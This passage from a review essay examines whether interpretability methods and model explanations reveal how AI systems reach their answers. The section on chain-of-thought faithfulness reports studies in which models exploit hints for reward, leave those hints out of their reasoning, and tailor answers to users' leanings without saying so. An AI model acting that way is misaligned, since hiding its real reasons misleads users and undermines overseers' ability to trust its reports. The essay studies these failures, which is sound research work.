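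Ablation on familiar inputs did not reliably predict which networks depended on their attention patterns on unfamiliar ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues think the networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but not on others. If so, an ablation that has no effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

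A third rule is the most troubling case for the mechanism premise, and nobody could have found it from the networks' answers to familiar strings. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would accept half of those that should be rejected and so score only about 75%.

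Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks later learned to override it only on familiar strings. Two findings support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through a stage of judging unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. No network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, kept the rule to the end. The researchers have not found the leftover mechanism inside the networks. If they are right, an explanation could correctly account for every answer on familiar strings and still leave out the mechanism that determines the answers on unfamiliar ones.

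### A simplified model that stops matching the original

Researchers usually simplify a network to explain it, and the simplification can introduce errors. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this for small transformers that predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. The matching opening bracket may be far back in the string. After `([]`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `)`. The training strings never had more than ten brackets open at once.

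The networks did this almost perfectly, even on bracket structures absent from their training data. A string's structure is the order in which its brackets open and close, regardless of their type, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. Accuracy was about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than those in training.

In the second layer, attention finds the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing a list of numbers at the current position with a list at each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues collected these lists from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most, a common first step in working out what a network represents.

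With just four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, it often gave different answers, although the original was still almost perfect. Someone who took the simplified network as the explanation would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The analysis suggests that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether the number of open brackets is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The simplified network with eight directions made errors much like the original's at moderate depths, but performed poorly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. A direction that varies little across familiar inputs contributes little to a summary of those inputs, even if the network needs it for unfamiliar ones.

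Another simplification made the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, whereas the original also gives a little to other positions. This version matched the original on both familiar and new structures, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right position the most attention but still answered wrongly because of information from the other positions. The simplification removed that interference and so hid a weakness of the original.

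The researchers found a similar but less uniform effect in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no clear difference on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for exact operations, such as closing a bracket or copying a name from earlier in the program. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

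Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions using both familiar and unfamiliar inputs might reduce these gaps. That would require a sample of the unfamiliar ones, which is the same difficulty Steel described.

### Name completion with changed prompts

The name-completion task gives a test in a language model. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and described what it does in three steps: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this description on prompts that repeat both names, such as:

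*Anna and Ben were at the library. Anna was tired. Ben gave a book to*

The three steps would discard both names and leave no answer. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the wrong one on about 89% of these prompts, so the description was wrong for them. The researchers also tried prompts in which the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

The table compares the full model with the circuit on its own. Each score is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the right name is than the wrong one, so a score of 3.48 means about 32 times more likely, and 1.23 means about 3.4 times.

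| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both names repeated | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the changed prompts, the circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the method for testing circuits, which replaces the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second mention of the wrong name. The isolated circuit therefore cannot detect that the right name is also repeated, and it always suppresses the wrong one. The full model detects both repetitions and picks the right name less reliably.

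When the researchers searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found all 26 of the original components again. They only had to add connections from the extra mentions of the right name, 10 for the first kind of prompt and 20 for the second. The enlarged circuits still recovered less than 80% of the full model's score. So the parts carried over to the new prompts, and mostly kept their roles, but the three-step algorithm did not. (The chess network's learning also carried over only partly, since it kept making legal moves on bizarre boards but stopped finding good ones.)

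Later work has found more variation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 versions of four tasks by changing details such as the wording or the number of people in the sentence. They found a separate circuit for each version in up to three language models, then tested whether it also worked on a related version. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For name completion, the figures were 3, 14 and 4.

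A circuit that works in only one direction may include everything that the easier version needs, so its failure in the other direction does not always mean that the model switches to a different mechanism. The seven failures in both directions are stronger evidence of a switch. But Rai and colleagues may also have overcounted successes, because they counted a failure only when a circuit scored too low on the other version. A circuit that did much better than the model, as in Nainani and colleagues' experiment, would have passed.

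Averaging over many prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit that handles both. On a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit contained parts of two mechanisms, but its high scores did not show this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that different wordings of the same task trigger different circuits. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that even swapping the first two names in a name-completion prompt subtly changes the circuit.

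Individual features also vary in how far they generalise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used only text to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and these also responded to pictures of the same things. This is impressive because images differ from text far more than one wording differs from another. By contrast, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat conversations and that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

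### A failure predicted from the mechanism

An explanation that holds on unfamiliar inputs should help people predict mistakes they have not yet seen. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted such mistakes by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters.

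In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. If the next word is "tin", the line reaches only 46, so the model writes it on the same line. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku keeps a running count of characters, compares it with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, and checks whether the next word fits. When they replaced the internal count with the average for a different count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly.

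Some attention heads measure lines by looking back from one line break to the previous one. The researchers examined these heads on other kinds of text and found that, in listings of code changes, they sometimes attend to the symbol pair "@@", which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose would disrupt the count. When the researchers inserted it into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to it as expected, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

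Any strange pair of symbols might have confused the model, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, mostly ones that looked like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the line break prediction more. This comparison makes it much less likely that the team found an odd input and explained it afterwards.

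The prediction depended on studying the heads outside the original task, because prose alone would have given the researchers no reason to try "@@". They compared symbol pairs on only one prompt, so the result shows that the mechanism can fail in this way but not how often it would in real documents.

### Causal and correlational evidence

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if the parts it describes do not cause that behaviour. Their bracket networks support this, because sign-matching heads predicted nesting even though they worked against it. Researchers could therefore extrapolate from these heads without tracing the process that produced the behaviour.

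But a sign of this kind is trustworthy only if someone has checked it on similar models. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small networks and could observe how each one handled unfamiliar strings. A company with one large language model cannot retrain it hundreds of times to learn which attention patterns go with which behaviour. It could use a sign found in smaller models, but the hierarchical heads became less predictive even when only the training settings changed.

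Causal evidence can come from a single model, as it did for Gurnee and colleagues. It can also suggest which changes to the input will cause trouble, which a correlation across models usually cannot. But an intervention on familiar inputs measures only what the model depends on for those inputs. Intervening on the unfamiliar inputs avoids this problem. Li and colleagues ablated heads on unfamiliar strings and discovered that some of them suppress nesting, and Huang and colleagues' causal check worked well partly because it ran on each new prompt.

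Interventions on the new inputs are therefore stronger evidence about the mechanism premise than correlations are. Correlations are more useful as a warning, because they take little work to check. For example, the lack of a hierarchical head in a bracket network is a reason to test whether it handles nesting correctly before using it, even though some networks without one do.

### A test for a deployed model

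Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To show why this is difficult, they describe a neuron that influences whether a translation uses a masculine word. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male", and no study of that data could show which. The researcher has two explanations that fit all the data so far, just as two rules fit the bracket networks' training data.

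A good test therefore uses the kinds of new input that the model will receive in use, and compares at least two explanations that make the same predictions for familiar inputs but different predictions for these. For a model that reads medical records, the new inputs might be records from another hospital. One explanation might be that the model uses the patient's symptoms, and another that it uses the layout of the form. Before running the model, the researchers would write down what each explanation predicts for every new record, including any wrong answers. They don't need the correct diagnoses for this step, because the mechanism premise concerns only what the model does.

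The predictions should also be more accurate than those of someone who knows only the model's test scores and how its developers trained it. This baseline matters because, in Li and colleagues' comparison, training settings alone gave a better forecast than the hierarchical heads alone when the predictor had already seen networks with the same settings. The researchers testing the explanation would then change the supposed cause inside the full model, on the new records, and check that the diagnosis changes as predicted. Using the full model avoids the error that made the name-completion circuit look better than it was.

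If an explanation correctly predicted all 300 independently chosen records, the rule of three would put its failure rate on records from that hospital below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A hospital with a different kind of form would need a new test, because an explanation can hold on one kind of new input and fail on another. Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention, for example, worked on new structures but failed on deeper ones. When the researchers cannot obtain the new inputs in advance, they can only test the explanation on the most varied substitutes they can find. The case for relying on the model then depends on how well those substitutes represent the inputs it will receive.

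## Whether explanations of single answers show people which answers to accept

The per-input argument avoids the problem of extrapolation. But in experiments, explanations often failed to identify the real cause of an answer, and people who read them were often no better at deciding which answers to accept.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map explains an image classifier's answer by colouring the pixels that supposedly mattered most. For a photograph of a bird, the map usually highlights the bird, which naturally suggests that the classifier used the right part of the image.

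In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the classifier. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognise objects, so a map of what the trained network learned should change. Maps made with plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, did change, as did maps made with GradCAM. But maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

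In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the false labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant for them. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier, produced maps that looked much like those of the methods that failed these checks. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may therefore have learned only that the picture contains a bird.

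Other methods failed in a way that people could easily miss. After the researchers randomized several blocks of weights, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's shape. But it barely correlated with the original map when they included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. It uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should leave out the other. Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the check, so its maps do sometimes depend on the model. That is little help to someone with a photograph of a single bird, because a good map and an outline of the bird may look alike. Passing every check of this kind shows only that a method's maps depend on the model. The checks can't show that a map is right, because nobody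 knows what the right map would be.

### A theorem about sharing out credit

As the flu example showed, two models can give each symptom of one patient the same credit, or Shapley value, as each other and still make different predictions for the next patient. People still often use such credits to judge what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods, these judgments can be no better than guessing.

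The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives the features add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the features don't interact, it gives each feature the credit that feature would get as the model's only input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

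The problem arises even in models with one feature. Suppose two models estimate an applicant's chance of getting a loan from income alone, and the baseline income is 20,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 20% | 20% |
| 49,000 | 58% | 62% |
| 50,000 (this applicant) | 60% | 60% |
| 51,000 | 62% | 58% |
| Credit for income | +40 points | +40 points |

With only one feature, completeness gives income credit for the full 40-point rise from 20% to 60%. The credit is the same for both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt the applicant under model B. Models can also respond identically to a small raise but give income different credit. A third model could match model A at every income near 50,000 but give 90% at the baseline, and the credit for income would then be −30 points.

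The proof generalises this. However the model behaves near the applicant's income, we can change its behaviour further away until the credit takes any value we choose. We therefore can't infer anything from the credit about how the model behaves near that income.

Suppose someone uses the credit to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let s be the chance of a correct decision for the rising model on which their rule does worst, and t the same for falling models. The theorem implies that

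s + t ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no rule based on the credit can beat these in the worst case.

The theorem applies only when the feature can take a range of values and some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. If the user knows that the model is a single straight line, the credit does reveal its direction.

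A worst-case result might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested how well the explanations could be used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and to detect whether the model is sensitive to it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

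Such mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on how well a treatment worked. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow, since a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the output.

Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. Someone who wants to know what a higher income would do can enter a higher income and look at the result. When ten features are varied at once, about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. This reliably shows how the model behaves near one input, but not whether that behaviour is a good reason for the answer.

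### Accurate explanations that outsiders can't verify

The person who receives an explanation often can't run the model. A rejected job applicant, for example, gets a decision and a reason from the company, which has an interest in looking fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether a group of applicants could catch a company inventing its reasons if they pooled the decisions and explanations they received.

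They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. Anchors have this form, and so, less explicitly, do LIME and gradients. Shapley values don't, because they specify no region. To check the rule, the auditor must compare its predictions with the model's decisions on other applicants in the same region.

Suppose the region consists of applicants who share 20 traits with the first applicant, and that half of all applicants have each trait, independently of the others. Only about one applicant in a million (2<sup>20</sup>) falls inside the region. The 10,000 pooled cases would probably include no one to compare with the first applicant, so an auditor could not tell a true explanation from an invented one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion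 to the share of the population inside the region.

Larger regions would be easier to audit, but a simple rule may not be accurate over a large region. In one example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere draws a flat boundary within a ball around that point, then either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3<sup>1−d</sup> of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

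The result assumes that the auditor sees only the cases that come in. An auditor who could choose inputs and run the model on them, or inspect its weights, might avoid the problem. When the data have few features, explanations can also cover regions large enough to check. But for images or long records, explanations alone can't make up for a lack of trust in the company that provides them.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

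Language models can explain their answers in words, and many now write out long reasoning before they answer. To test whether that reasoning includes the real cause of the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

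Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. When models learned during training to exploit such hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with their size. It also varied by hint, at 79.4% for an answer key obtained without permission but only 35.5% for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

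These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A second scoring method, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, raised the overall rate for Young's cases to 82.6%. For hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor in their reasoning, but the stricter judge checked whether the argument depended on the hint and often decided that it did not.

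Even the stricter figure would make the reasoning useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers follow a bad hint and that this is stated in the reasoning for 14 of them. Rejecting those 14 leaves 86 answers, of which 6 (7%) follow a bad hint, down from 20%. Readers therefore have a strong reason to reject an answer when the reasoning includes such a statement, but only a weak reason to accept one when it doesn't.

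Most users read the final answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it at all. A keyword search found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of Young's cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not in 55.4% of 10,506 cases from the same experiment.

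Models that work as agents are also influenced by material the user may never read. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's political or moral leanings. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw messages from which the model had to infer the leaning.

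The answers followed the user's leanings about half the time, regardless of where the signs came from. But all 15 models were 8 to 77 percentage points less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when the signs came through a tool. They were also less likely to state it when they had to infer the leaning from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. The reasoning was therefore least informative about the influences that users would find hardest to notice on their own.

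Tests with planted hints work only on models that the hints mislead. As models improve, the hints mislead fewer of them, and researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores every hint. These tests also can't show whether the rest of a model's reasoning is faithful.

### Predicting the next answer

Researchers also test explanations for simulatability, which is how well they help a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the rule the model uses.

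Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. Participants first made predictions without explanations, then studied explanations and tried again. Only two of the five kinds of explanation tested on film reviews and census-style tables clearly helped. LIME improved predictions for tables, and explanations that compared the input with typical examples helped people predict how changes to an input would affect the output. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help.

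In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the source of the penguin example, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models. They found that the explanations often led readers to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions. They measured how often people predicted correctly with an explanation, but not how often they would have done so without one.

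*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that comparison and gets a more encouraging result. Its measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the percentage by which it reduces an observer's errors in predicting a model's answers. If the observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, errors fall from 30% to 21%, a gain of 30%. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age, and used five other language models as the observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

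Some of this gain may have little to do with any information the model has about itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by even less for the other families. Models that agree on an answer may well share their reasons, so the substitute explanations could be accurate too. Still, an outsider's guess at why a model would give this answer provides most of the benefit.

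Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. On moral dilemmas like this, the average gain was only 6%, compared with 43% on predictions of diabetes.

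Explanations may help people less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of a yes-or-no question. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough to be chance. Strong language models that judged the same kind of material improved by about 15 points, and weak ones by about 30. Yet explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

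The participants' notes suggest that the explanations helped unevenly because only some stated a criterion that also settled the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible students helped one participant predict an answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the new question. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant confidently but wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

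Developers could also train models to give more predictive explanations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when another model can use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed input. Such training would strengthen the cause premise, but whether people accept the right answers would still depend on how they use the explanations.

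### What people do with explanations

An explanation can make people accept more answers without making them better at choosing which to accept. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The user accepts 72 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, and so ends up with the right answer 80 times. If explanations raise acceptance to 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the user accepts 76 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, which is still 80.

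In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explaining a model's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The advice made participants more accurate, but adding explanations did not raise accuracy more than showing the model's confidence did.

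Seeing how the whole model works did not help people decide which answers to accept either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some participants saw the entire formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting its output but no better at deciding when to follow it. Participants who saw a formula's workings were also worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake.

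The mistakes involved unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. A formula that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will greatly overprice such an apartment, and anyone who can see the formula has enough information to notice this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. In terms of the global argument, these participants knew the whole mechanism but failed to ask whether it was sound for this input.

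A language model's written explanations also make people rely more on its answers, whether the answers are correct or incorrect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

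Few experiments bear directly on the choice between local and global explanations. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave 96 people only accuracy figures for models that read handwritten digits. Another 100 people saw the accuracy figures and a map of the whole dataset that marked where a model was uncertain, with examples of individual digits. This second group placed more trust in the more certain of two models, as the researchers had intended. When asked what they had based their trust on, 36 people named the overall number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual examples.

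However, both kinds of explanation appeared together, so the study can't show which worked better. It also measured how much people said they trusted a model, not whether they accepted its right answers and rejected its wrong ones. The map made no significant difference to satisfaction or trust. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the map more than the plain figures, but this result (p = 0.070) was not significant at the 0.05 threshold they had set.

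*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared four levels of explanation for loan decisions and found that trust rose with each level, from 2.98 to 4.22 out of 5. The study had only 15 participants, so this is weak evidence. Participants were also more accepting of a deliberately bad model, about 65% accurate, when they could follow or question its reasoning. If that held up in a larger study, it would be another case of explanations raising trust in a model that didn't deserve it.

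### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, because people could find the exit almost as quickly without them. In hard mazes, an explanation that highlighted the suggested route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. They could check whether the highlighted route hit a wall much more quickly than they could find a route themselves.

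The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Explanations that were harder to follow led to more over-reliance, and a larger reward for being right led to less. On this account, participants in many earlier studies sensibly ignored the explanations, because reading them carefully would have taken about as much work as doing the task.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps a person make better decisions than the person or the model would make alone only if it lets the person verify the model's answer. Most explanations don't allow this. For example, a list of the words that made a classifier call a review positive still leaves the reader to decide whether the review is positive.

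The same model can give one answer that is easy to check and another that is hard to check, even when the questions are almost the same. If it answers that 8,051 is not a prime number and explains that it equals 83 × 97, a reader can confirm this with one multiplication. If it answers that 8,053 is prime, there is no equally short explanation, and a reader with no better method would have to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89.

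A user can check the model's factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, whether they came from a guess, memorized training data or a hint. The explanation serves as evidence about the number, so it doesn't have to be faithful to how the model found the factors. The same is true of a route through a maze, or of a quotation that the user can look up in the source. Because the user has checked the answer themselves, they are no longer relying on the model in the strict sense.

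The cause premise matters most when no such check is available. Nobody can confirm today that a borrower will repay a loan in five years, or that a patient's cancer will not return. An explanation of such a prediction can list income and past debts, or the size of the tumour, and a knowledgeable reader can judge whether these are good reasons. But that judgement helps only if they are the model's actual reasons, which the reader can't tell from the explanation alone. An explanation can still expose a plainly bad reason, such as a patient's ID number. When the stated reasons are all sensible, the reader needs other evidence that the explanation is faithful, such as a test showing that changing the stated cause changes the model's prediction.
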